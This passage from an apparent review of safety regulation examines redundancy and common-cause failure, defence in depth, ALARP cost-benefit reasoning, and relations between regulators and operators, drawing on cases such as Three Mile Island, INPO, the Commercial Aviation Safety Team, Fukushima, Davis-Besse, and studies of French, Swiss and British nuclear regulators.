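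Sagan showed how redundancy could backfire, but had little evidence of how often it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on the strength of these effects, and showed how much the result depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force soon becomes almost perfectly effective and remains so well past 15 guards. Bunn added that a larger force can pair guards on critical tasks, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone.

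Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three effects on a computer. Shared failure made security fall as the guard force grew, because some guards secretly worked for the attackers. Guards who relied on each other made this worse. Riskier behaviour did not cause a fall by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation is weak evidence about real sites, because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a site hires more guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them.

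INSAG set two rules in the IAEA's 1996 report to prevent riskier operation. An operator may not keep running a plant with one protection missing just because the others still work, and it may not use emergency plans to excuse a poor design. A similar rule would have required the Challenger managers to ask whether the first O-ring was good enough without the second.

### Diversity, separation and testing

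Engineers reduce the share of failures with a common cause mainly by separating the protections physically, building them differently from one another, and testing them regularly.

Separation means, for example, putting two sets of emergency cables in different rooms so that one fire cannot burn both. It is harder to specify than it sounds. Downer describes how American and European regulators applied an identically worded rule on separating redundant wiring to the Boeing 747-400. The Europeans read "segregation" more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the approval process, and two versions of the aircraft now exist. The difference in interpretation came to light only when the regulators had to judge a real aircraft.

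Diversity in design helps prevent a single flaw from disabling both a system and its backup. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance computer on its first flight in 1996, but both computers ran the same software. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other when the software couldn't handle a large number, and the rocket broke up. Two programs written by separate teams might not have failed together. Some aircraft also measure altitude in three ways, by air pressure, radar and satellite, because conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect the others.

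Diverse designs are still not fully independent. Downer notes that engineers with similar training often solve a problem in similar ways and tend to agree on what counts as a normal environment. Two engines of different design may both fail if they hit a bird much larger than either design team expected. In experiments, diverse designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict.

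Regular testing finds backups that have failed while idle. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737 because a backup part in its rudder control could break without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. But testing and maintenance can also cause redundant parts to fail together. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff checked all three engines and left the oil seals off each of them, and several engines failed in flight. An airline can reduce that risk by having a different team service each engine.

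### Institutions as layers

The IAEA's 2017 report applies the same reasoning to organisations, treating the industry, the regulator and the stakeholders as three layers of protection. The industry and the regulator each contain further layers. In the industry, the operator's own checks come first, followed by pressure from the country's other nuclear companies, peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and international reviews under bodies such as the IAEA. INSAG wants each operator to have a safety oversight group that reports to the top of the company and stays outside the chain of command that runs the plant. It regards groupthink as the organisational equivalent of a common-cause failure.

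Japan had most of these layers in 2011. It had an advanced industry and an experienced regulator, and an IAEA team had reviewed its regulatory system in 2007. But the operator of Fukushima Daiichi had underestimated how high a tsunami could be, and the regulator had not corrected the error by making it prepare for a higher one.

INSAG asks the three layers to be both independent of and open to each other. It adds that the cultures of operator and regulator are connected, because each one's behavior affects the other. This makes full independence impossible, but the beta-factor model offers a rough way to judge when closer contact is worth the loss of independence.

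Suppose three institutions each miss one serious flaw in five, and 5% of those misses come from assumptions they all share. About 1.7% of flaws get past all three. Now suppose years of joint work halve each institution's miss rate to one in ten, but raise the proportion of misses that come from shared assumptions to 20%. About 2.1% of flaws now get past all three, so the public is slightly less safe even though each institution has become better at finding flaws.

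These figures are invented, and nobody has measured β for a regulator and an operator. They still suggest judging each kind of sharing by whether it reduces the number of flaws that everyone misses. Access to the operator's design files probably does, because it lets outsiders find errors they could not otherwise see. If everyone relies on the same estimate of the highest possible wave, the number of missed flaws probably increases.

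By the same reasoning, civil society is more useful than one would expect from its technical resources. A residents' committee that finds only one flaw in five would still catch a fifth of the flaws that experts miss, if its errors are unrelated to theirs. The committee would lose some of this advantage if it took all its technical advice from the operator.

### The price of another layer

Defence in depth has no natural stopping point, since engineers can always imagine one more layer. Optimisation provides a stopping point by setting a spending limit.

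Suppose a plant needs its four layers of protection to stop a fault once in 100 years, 100 people would die if all four failed, and the plant will run for another 25 years. Each layer fails one time in ten, and 10% of the failures have a shared cause. With £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the ALARP formula gives a spending limit of about £30,000 for a fifth layer and about £4.5 million for reducing the shared fraction to 1%, perhaps by moving the switchboards to higher ground. Under these assumptions, the operator should make its existing layers more independent before adding another.

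However, an engineer who assumed that the layers were independent would calculate a spending limit of £45,000 for the fifth layer and zero for moving the switchboards, because that assumption leaves no shared failures to remove. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore value the most useful measure at zero, with no sign in the result that anything is wrong.

INSAG limited this problem by restricting where the calculation applies. In the IAEA's 1996 report, INSAG lists common causes among the things that probability methods measure poorly, but still makes designers responsible for limiting them. For the first three levels, designers use cautious assumptions without relying on explicit probabilities. At Level 4, INSAG asks operators of existing plants to keep the likelihood and size of a severe accident as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.

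The number and strength of the layers can also vary with the amount of radioactive material in a plant and how easily it could spread. This matters for small modular reactors, which INSAG covers in the IAEA addendum *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). For the plants it considered in 1996, INSAG held that operators and authorities must keep the Level 5 emergency plans even if they expected every earlier level to work.

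## Accident inquiries and institutional histories: how principles came to be shared

Optimisation and defence in depth began as methods engineers used within their own organisations. Accident inquiries and institutional histories can trace how whole industries came to share them, because they reconstruct who knew what, the order of events and how one organisation influenced another. They cannot show how many accidents a shared principle prevented, since inquiries only examine cases where something went wrong.

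### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that a crew at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier and recovered in time, but that nobody had clearly warned other plants.

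The Kemeny Commission concluded that the industry must go beyond obeying the regulations and "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described in detail how it worked by then.

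INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and discuss its findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team watched the crew handle emergencies in a simulator and looked at how the plant trained people and corrected its faults. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

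Each site then received a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and the remaining 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger conference dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

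Michael Morris, whose company owned two reactors and dozens of other power plants, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could also see the grades and charged lower premiums to sites with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none had ever tried.

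Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth history of this system, and its title sums up why the utilities accepted it. Industry officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities saw that one badly run plant could ruin all of them. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same motive. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry hold each other to a common morality. INPO spelled out what a responsible plant manager or control-room operator does, so that a peer could say when someone had fallen short.

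Peer pressure took time to work. According to an industry presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. INPO's reputation for toughness dates from its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant did not shut until the NRC ordered it to in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's recovery plan, and this peer pressure forced out several executives.

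Electric utilities also tried self-policing without a strong regulator. They opposed rules on toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

American reactors became more reliable after 1979, and by 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. The oil spill commission thought INPO appeared to have helped, but its effect is hard to measure because the NRC was tightening its own requirements at the same time. For example, both organisations had been pressing for better training, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

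The arrangement also led the NRC to reduce some of its own oversight, as GAO, Congress's audit office, documented in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine management at ten plants. The next year it cut the number to between three and six because INPO was making similar evaluations. By 1991 GAO found no sign that the NRC was still substituting INPO's work for its own.

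The arrangement also left the public less informed. When the NRC found a fault that might affect several plants, it normally published a notice, and it issued about 90 a year. Over two years it withheld about 12 because INPO had already warned the operators privately. One concerned relief valves that workers had set wrongly at three plants. INPO argued that publishing its reports would make plants defensive and less candid, which is plausible, but the NRC's own notices did not depend on anyone's candour. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also asked whether an institute the industry funds can judge it impartially.

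### Choosing safety measures from shared data in aviation

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. To pursue it, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), joined manufacturers, airlines, and the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions in forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997.

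Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007). Each organisation sent a senior person who could commit it to specific actions. Membership was voluntary, but every member was supposed to support the measures the team agreed on. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

The team began with crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts took ten well-documented accidents, broke each into a sequence of events, and marked every point where someone had done the wrong thing or failed to do the right one. They then listed 106 measures that might have prevented the accidents and scored each for effectiveness. A separate group asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable in time, free of lengthy rule-making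 and acceptable to the public. Other analysts followed the same steps and listed 192 possible measures for landing accidents and 292 for loss of control in flight. The team dropped most of the measures, and by October 2007 it had merged the best into 65 projects and completed 40 of them.

To rank the projects, the team estimated how much of the harm in past accidents each would have prevented:

share of risk removed = sum of (severity of each past accident × chance of preventing it) ÷ sum of all severities

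Suppose the record contains two accidents, one with a severity of 1 and the other 0.5. A cockpit warning that would have had an 80% chance of preventing the worse accident, and no effect on the other, removes 0.8 of the total severity of 1.5, or 53% of the risk.

By this method the team estimated that its measures had removed 73% of the risk by 2007. They would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. The team put the average cost of accidents at $90 per flight and expected its plan to reduce that to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. It rejected other measures because they would have cost a lot for little extra safety. The operators, the regulator and the workforce used the same figures to weigh cost against safety, and the members then paid for the measures they had agreed on.

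The 73% is less reliable than it looks because it estimates how the measures would have performed against accidents the team had already studied, and the people who chose the measures also made the estimate. A count of deaths is better evidence. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team together with new aircraft, regulations and other work. Some of the fall might have happened anyway. Duke (2003), in *Safer Skies*, notes that the official goal used the accident rates of 1994 to 1996 as its baseline, and that those were unusually bad years. Accident rates usually fall somewhat after such years even if the industry changes nothing.

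But the improvement lasted, and luck alone would not explain that. The federal performance report *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) reports between 0.1 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million people on board in each financial year from 2016 to 2020, against targets of about 6. The record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

The team had meanwhile begun looking for risks that had not yet caused a crash, which partly answers the objection that it learned only from old accidents. According to the American road safety agency (NHTSA, 2016), airlines responsible for 99% of US commercial operations were voluntarily contributing data, which analysts used to check whether the team's measures were working. No passenger organisation belonged to the team, so the team itself judged whether a measure would be acceptable to the public.

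### Japan: a regulator that shared too much

Japan's nuclear operator and regulator also agreed with each other. In July 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the accident at Fukushima Daiichi on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. It described what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the operators for much of its expertise.

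The commission's most damaging evidence concerned the tsunami. Both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instruction to act. Each could treat the other's silence as a sign that the matter was not urgent.

The closeness also weakened the operators. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) cites a private inquiry's criticism that operators excused themselves by saying they had met the government's standards. Kemeny had warned American utilities against the same attitude in 1979. An operator that aims only to meet the regulator's standards stops looking for dangers they don't cover, and Japan's regulator relied on operators to point out those dangers.

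The parliamentary inquiry is strong evidence of how collusion left the plant exposed, but much weaker evidence that close relations between regulators and operators make accidents more likely in general, because it examined a single country after a disaster. Suppose 100 plants have regulators who work closely with the operator, and three of them have a serious accident. Another 100 have regulators who keep their distance, and six of them do. An inquiry into any of the first three accidents could truthfully explain how closeness contributed, even though closeness had halved the risk overall. To discover that it had lowered the risk, someone would also have to study the 97 plants with close regulators that had no serious accident.

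### Davis-Besse: a delay that both sides accepted

The Davis-Besse case is unusually useful because the inspector general and the commissioners of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, publicly disagreed about what had gone wrong. In August 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of a reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. The NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

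FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the head of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions.

On 7 March 2002, during that shutdown, the company found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the leaking nozzles had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the cooling water. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

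The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. He noted that one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden. He also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant, although the law allowed them to close one if they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe.

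The commissioners replied within days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote on behalf of all of them that most of the findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC's experts had agreed unanimously that the short delay posed no significant safety concern. The inspection later found cracks of the size and type they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, so he considered judging the decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

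Meserve was right about the corrosion. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A fair assessment of the decision has to leave out the hole in the vessel head and use only what the NRC knew in November 2001.

Some of the criticism survives that test. The commissioners conceded that staff had not recorded the basis for the decision when they made it, and the NRC set out its safety evaluation only a year later, in a letter dated 3 December 2002. Staff had also misunderstood one of the precautions, an extra operator in the control room, although Meserve said this had not affected their risk estimate. The 31 December deadline had no scientific basis. It gave plants five months to prepare, so staff had no good answer when FirstEnergy asked why that date was safer than a slightly later one. The argument had shifted from whether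 FirstEnergy could show that the plant was safe to whether the NRC could justify its deadline.

The dispute over motives is harder to settle. A senior official in the inspector general's office told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that the office stood by its report but had never said that staff sacrificed public safety or gave too much weight to money. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of the office's own finding. The evidence better fits a milder reading, which is that the NRC and FirstEnergy both believed a regulator should not impose costs without a safety benefit, and that this shared belief made a delay of a few weeks look reasonable to both. The principle is sound, but the experts who applied it were considering the wrong hazard.

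The NRC had given Davis-Besse extra time before. In 1979 it identified a weakness in the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators and recommended a third backup pump, but it let the utility study alternatives first. In the mid-1980s, before anyone had installed the pump, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the whole system. The NRC has no doubt allowed many other delays that ended without incident, and nobody investigates those, so the two that ended badly at Davis-Besse may not reflect a pattern.

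Several layers of protection failed at once, and INPO's regular evaluations also missed the corrosion. The NRC later identified the plant's safety culture as a key contributor. It also examined its own conduct. *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two. But in 2004 GAO was concerned that some of the problems in NRC programmes that had contributed to the incident persisted, even though both GAO and the NRC had identified them beforehand.

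### France: common training and the normalisation of Fukushima

In France, regulators and operators came to share principles mainly through education and careers. *Supplely regulating nuclear risks* (Mangeon and Pallez, 2018) reconstructs the years from 1960 to 1985 from about 300 archived documents and a few interviews. It describes a "small world" in which engineers from the atomic energy commission, the state utility EDF and later the ministries had attended the same schools and moved between the same organisations. When France created a nuclear regulator in 1973, its offices were on one of the atomic energy commission's sites.

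These engineers wrote few binding rules. EDF submitted a safety report for each plant, and a standing group of experts discussed it until they agreed. The group included people from the regulator, the ministries, EDF and the rest of the industry. Insiders called the method "French cooking". It worked partly because France had only one operator, whereas Germany had five in 1980.

France adopted some American safety principles along with an American reactor design. Around 1970 it gave up its own reactor type for the American one, and its first two plants of the new type followed American regulations because France had none that suited them. EDF used a plant in Pennsylvania as the reference for the one at Fessenheim. French engineers soon began writing their own rules, partly because they wanted a national technology. Mangeon worked for the French state's nuclear safety institute, a successor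 to one of the organisations he studied. This gave him good access to its archives but may also have influenced his view of those organisations.

A system like this can get through an accident without changing much. In *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima*, the sociologists Tillement and Borraz draw on the Agoras research project, which followed French nuclear institutions after 2011. They argue that the reforms after Chernobyl had given European regulators and operators a common set of tools for dealing with accidents. After Fukushima, the two groups quickly used these tools to explain what had happened, put every plant through the same "stress tests" and agree on limited changes to the standards. The response was impressively fast, but it also treated a catastrophe as a case that existing procedures could handle. Tillement and Borraz call this normalising the accident, and they think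 it helped convince the industry and the French authorities that the system needed no deep reform.

They give the close ties between EDF, the regulator and the regulator's technical experts as a second reason. The disaster gave the authorities a brief opportunity to demand more of operators, but relations then returned to what they had been. Even when one organisation accepted an uncomfortable finding, it could do little without the others. Political and civil society leaders used the accident to challenge how closed the sector was, but the division between experts and laypeople did not change. Foreign commentators had stressed Japan's deference to authority and its lack of an independent regulator, which made it easier to believe that such an accident could not happen in Europe.

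Tillement and Borraz present this explanation as a hypothesis, and whether it holds depends on what counts as real change. France created a rapid response force to help plants in an emergency, and in 2014 it published a national plan for nuclear accidents. The researchers observed the annual emergency exercises and saw little difference in how the authorities ran them. Their observations are good evidence about the exercises, but less so about reactors.

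Europe may also have changed less after Fukushima because it had already done more. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters on the emergency vents of containment buildings. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* recounts that American and Japanese regulators did not, and that the American industry thought the filters too expensive. At Fukushima, unfiltered gas from three reactors contaminated land and forced about 100,000 people to leave their homes for years. Japan then made filters compulsory. In the United States, NRC staff recommended requiring them, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million per reactor, but the commissioners decided against it.

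## Interviews and self-assessments: how regulators and operators shape each other's safety culture

Accident inquiries mostly examine relationships that failed, so researchers have to ask regulators and operators how they affect each other in ordinary years. The answers cover everyday dealings that no inquiry would look into, but they come from people describing their own conduct.

### Influence in both directions

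The broadest study of this mutual influence is the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024). The agency found no earlier large study of how a nuclear regulator influences an operator's safety culture, and very little work on how operators influence regulators. In 2022 its working group on safety culture held 49 interviews in 13 countries with 60 people, including directors, managers and inspectors. Of these interviews, 22 were with regulators and 27 with operators, 11 of them in Japan. Each lasted between 90 minutes and two hours.

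The resulting model has seven factors on each side. Three are background factors: the regulatory regime, the organisation's competence, and its leadership. They affect how the two organisations communicate, how far they trust each other, and how individual staff behave when they meet. The seventh factor, the ability to learn from these contacts, determines whether the two cultures improve or decline together.

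An operator's safety culture can start to decline when an inspector specifies exactly how to fix every fault. The operator's staff do as they are told and stop looking for better solutions, and when someone questions a decision, they answer that the regulator required it. The regulator sees a passive operator and writes more detailed instructions. The agency calls this a "prescriptive compliance spiral". Statistics can have a similar effect. One interviewee said that when regulators count reportable events, operators sometimes take unnecessary measures to avoid having any, which leaves everyone with fewer events to learn from.

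Influence can also be much gentler. One interviewee described a plant where an inspector had found minor faults before the staff did. The plant manager was remorseful and wanted to know why the staff had not found them first. At a fuel facility, work to remove old hazards had slowed, partly because the regulator was bureaucratic and overcautious. The regulator brought senior people together to agree on a safety goal, dropped paperwork it considered unnecessary and left the operator to propose solutions. Work then began at several facilities and sped up at others. This is one of the few examples in the study with a result beyond the relationship between regulator and operator, although the agency gives no figures for it.

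Operators have no formal power over regulators, and many interviewees had never thought much about influence in that direction. When they did, they mentioned knowledge first. Resident inspectors learn how the plant works by attending the operator's training courses, where they may also pick up the operator's assumptions. Regulators more readily accept documents from departments with a good reputation, and an operator with strong internal reviews may find that inspectors "step back a little". The agency admits that this respect can make a regulator less inquisitive.

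Operators can also pressure regulators by setting unreasonable deadlines, stressing the cost of a measure, bypassing inspectors to talk to their superiors, or threatening to complain to the government that the regulator is obstructing business. When an operator withholds information, the regulator usually becomes stricter.

The agency recommends what it calls "accountability-oriented, enabling regulation". The regulator sets goals, checks the operator's processes and self-assessments, and leaves the methods to the operator. The regulator relies heavily on dialogue and trust, but returns to detailed instructions if an operator's safety culture is weak. The agency says its study supports the view that plants are safer under this approach than under a mainly prescriptive one.

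In the interviews, experienced regulators and operators preferred the enabling approach. Nobody compared the safety records of plants under the two approaches, so the interviews cannot establish that it makes plants safer. Operators would have reason to prefer it even if it did nothing for safety. The agency's literature review includes work by Black (2014) on regulators who sought co-operation and were slow to act or, in one case, "simply too trusting". The approach also depends on the regulator's ability to recognise a weak safety culture. The agency notes that when an operator lets its training deteriorate, the effect on safety can take a long time to appear. Until then, a regulator that trusted the operator would see little in its results to suggest a problem.

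The agency found no significant differences of opinion between regulators and operators, and suggests that the industry's strong international networks may partly explain this. The choice of interviewers may be another reason. The working group consists of regulators, and many of the interviews took place in the interviewer's own country, so some operators were probably describing their regulator to one of its employees. The agency promised anonymity, but managers might still have held back criticism.

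The sample also affects what gets reported as a problem. Interviewees complained that disclosure laws and live broadcasts of meetings made frank discussion harder. None of them spoke for civil society, and a residents' committee might well consider those broadcasts its best source of information.

### Switzerland: one definition, two readings

Questions about one regulator's relationship with its operators produced much less agreement. In a master's thesis at Lund University, *Safety Culture in Nuclear Power Operation and Regulation in Switzerland*, Schmid (2010) looked for the cause of tensions between the country's four nuclear power stations and its regulator, ENSI. Schmid interviewed all the plant managers, some of their deputies, ENSI's directors and senior managers, and its human factors specialists. Each interview took two to four hours. The managers would not accept a tape recorder,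 so Schmid took notes and read the critical passages back to them.

Schmid first compared documents from both sides and found the same definitions of safety culture in similar wording. In the interviews, everyone called safety the highest principle. ENSI's directors said even the ground rules were the same, but operators and inspectors interpreted them quite differently.

ENSI's guidelines were the clearest case. Operators regarded the guidelines as leaving them some choice in how to comply, but complained that inspectors insisted on every detail. They suspected that inspectors with little operating experience followed the text word for word to cover their own uncertainty. Some of ENSI's managers agreed that inspectors lacked such experience. They defended the guidelines as a reflection of international standards, though they thought some went into too much detail. Operators found the rules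 too tight in some places and too vague in others, and the people planning new plants wanted more detail.

The two sides also disagreed about punishment. Many safety specialists favour a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. Operators thought ENSI had a punitive culture and behaved like the police. However, a new nuclear law required ENSI to act against individuals for negligence, and several of its managers disliked that duty. This part of the conflict came more from the law than from different beliefs about safety, so more discussion between ENSI and the operators could not have resolved it.

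All but one of the interviewees mentioned nationality. Nine out of ten new ENSI recruits were German, because the operators had already hired most of the Swiss specialists. Schmid concluded that the Swiss look for consensus while the Germans are more willing to engage in open conflict, and called this the main problem in the relationship. The evidence for this is weak, because many of the recruits were also young and had never worked in a plant, and the interviews cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of inexperience.

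Some of ENSI's managers said relations were becoming cooler and more formal, but that this did no harm and might even improve safety. Schmid also thought some tension was healthy and wanted the two roles to remain distinct. This is hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Energy Agency's emphasis on trust, and neither study has the safety data to settle the question. Schmid spoke mainly to senior people, who said tensions were worse at lower levels, and the detailed transcript is confidential. Still, managers admitted that their own inspectors lack experience, which is more convincing than general praise of openness.

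### A regulator and its reputation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed its own culture in 2019 and then commissioned a study from Alliance Manchester Business School. *An Independent Culture Assessment of the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, by Clarke, Holman and Siegl, used several methods so that the results could be checked against one another. The researchers held 19 interviews, seven of them with outsiders such as operators, other regulators and campaign groups. They also ran nine focus groups with 50 staff, received 312 survey responses from about half the workforce, reviewed more than 60 documents and observed seven meetings.

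They concluded that ONR's most basic assumption was the importance of its reputation as an effective regulator. Its reputation matters because ONR tries to persuade operators before it uses its legal powers, and persuasion works only if operators respect the regulator. One participant thought that operators would behave worse if they saw ONR as weak, possibly making operations less safe.

But staff also described a "fear of failure", and some said that colleagues would rather not try something than risk it going wrong. The researchers heard of single mistakes that still affected people's chances of promotion after years of good work. In the survey, staff were least likely to agree with statements about feeling free to raise concerns and report errors, a result that would worry a regulator if it came from an operator.

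The researchers also compared ONR's four stated values with what people told them about its behaviour:

| Stated value | As outsiders described it | As staff described it |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Approachable, understanding and engaged | Kind colleagues and strong teams |
| Fair | Respectful of other views, but inspectors were inconsistent and some treated women unfairly | Unequal treatment of corporate staff, lower grades and women |
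| Accountable | Explained its decisions well | Found it hard to hold people to account |
| Open-minded | Receptive to operators' new ideas, but inflexible in its own ways | Did not always welcome feedback |

Only the first value clearly shaped behaviour both inside and outside ONR. The values staff followed in practice included risk aversion, attention to process and protecting ONR's reputation.

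This is stronger evidence than the international interviews, because the researchers did not work for ONR and the survey and focus groups produced similar findings. It is strongest on ONR's internal culture. The evidence on how outsiders see ONR comes from seven interviews and a few meetings, and operators who depend on ONR's approval had reason to be complimentary.

Clarke and her colleagues quote the Japanese parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima, which found that regulators had put their own institutional wellbeing before public safety. They did not find this at ONR. They thought its caution suited regulating a hazardous industry and did harm mainly when ONR applied it to its own internal changes. But a regulator that fears blame has a motive to ask operators for more than the risk justifies. One participant described ONR's attitude to something that works for 97% of people as "we want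 the extra 3% as well".

### Should an aviation regulator adopt the idea?

Clarke and colleagues noted that researchers do not agree on what a regulator's culture consists of. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, faced the same problem when it considered whether the Federal Aviation Administration's aviation safety office should adopt "regulatory safety culture". The term means a safety culture defined specifically for regulators.

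The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) called the idea of a regulator's safety culture promising but found too little research to define it or to distinguish it from an operator's safety culture. The report encouraged the office to follow the research and to study how regulators had failed at Fukushima and in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It also suggested that the agency fund further work. Even without a finished theory, it recommended that the office identify the traits it should model for the companies it oversees.

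The committee also noticed that existing lists of a good regulator's traits cover leadership, openness and learning, but none directly covers the ability and willingness to act decisively when a hazard appears. A regulator could therefore score well on these lists and still fail to act on a known danger, as Japan's regulator failed to act before Fukushima.

### Britain's argument about risk aversion

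In 2025 the British government asked whether its nuclear regulators had the opposite fault. Its Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, received over 100 responses to a call for evidence, including some from civil society groups. The taskforce's interim report appeared in August, and ONR (2025) welcomed the feedback in it that ONR's regulation was effective.

ONR (2025) agreed in its September reply to the taskforce that a healthy system needs timely challenge. It was looking for ways to convince operators that they could contest a decision without delay or other bad consequences. The industry's trade association had recently recommended guidance on how to challenge regulatory judgements. Both suggest that operators were reluctant to challenge ONR, yet operators in the Manchester study had called it open to challenge. Perhaps they felt free to raise points in a meeting but not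 to contest a formal judgement.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce concluded in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that there was a "deeply ingrained culture of complacency and extreme risk aversion across the sector", and it blamed the industry as well as the regulators. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to cut costs or contest disproportionate demands.

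If the taskforce is right, British operators and regulators already shared a culture in practice, in which the regulator asked for too much and the operator paid without complaint. In Japan, the failure of regulator and operator to challenge each other had left a plant underprotected. In Britain, the complaint is that the same failure made protection needlessly expensive.

#### The joint principles

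The UK government's *Ways of Working*, published on 26 November 2025, sets out principles for applying two legal duties: reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and using the "best available techniques" to protect the environment. It contains one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, and adds no new legal requirements.

The overarching principle is optimisation in a broad sense. Operators and regulators should consider all relevant risks together, including those that a safety measure shifts from the public to workers or from the present generation to future ones. They should assess the facility as a whole rather than part by part. They should also watch for cautious assumptions that accumulate through an analysis until the calculated risk bears little relation to the real one.

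Several of the supporting principles address the kind of dispute Schmid found in Switzerland. Regulators should make clear which of their statements are law and which are only guidance. Operators may demonstrate compliance in different ways, and need not commission a new study where established good practice fits the case. Both sides should talk early in a project. Anyone who doubts a decision should be able to get a second opinion, where appropriate from a separate part of the organisation.

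Another principle is that the regulator judges compliance separately from making its overall decision. ONR may find that an operator does not fully comply and still allow the work to continue, because it can consider wider factors. This distinction is useful, but outsiders cannot conclude that a project fully met the ALARP duty just because it went ahead.

The text repeatedly mentions the need to know when "enough evidence is enough", but gives no threshold. The closest it comes is saying that evidence can be lighter when a risk is hard to distinguish from the risks people accept in daily life. It records agreement on how to discuss a hard case but not on the answer, and it leaves the disproportion factor as open as before.

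The principles include some protection against excessive closeness. Under them, regulators should limit early involvement so that operators do not mistake it for approval. But both sides should keep to positions they have already agreed unless circumstances change. This saves work and stops a new inspector from reopening every question, but it could also preserve an old mistake, such as a wrong estimate of the highest possible wave. New information is a valid reason to reconsider a position, but someone has to look for it.

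#### Who wrote them

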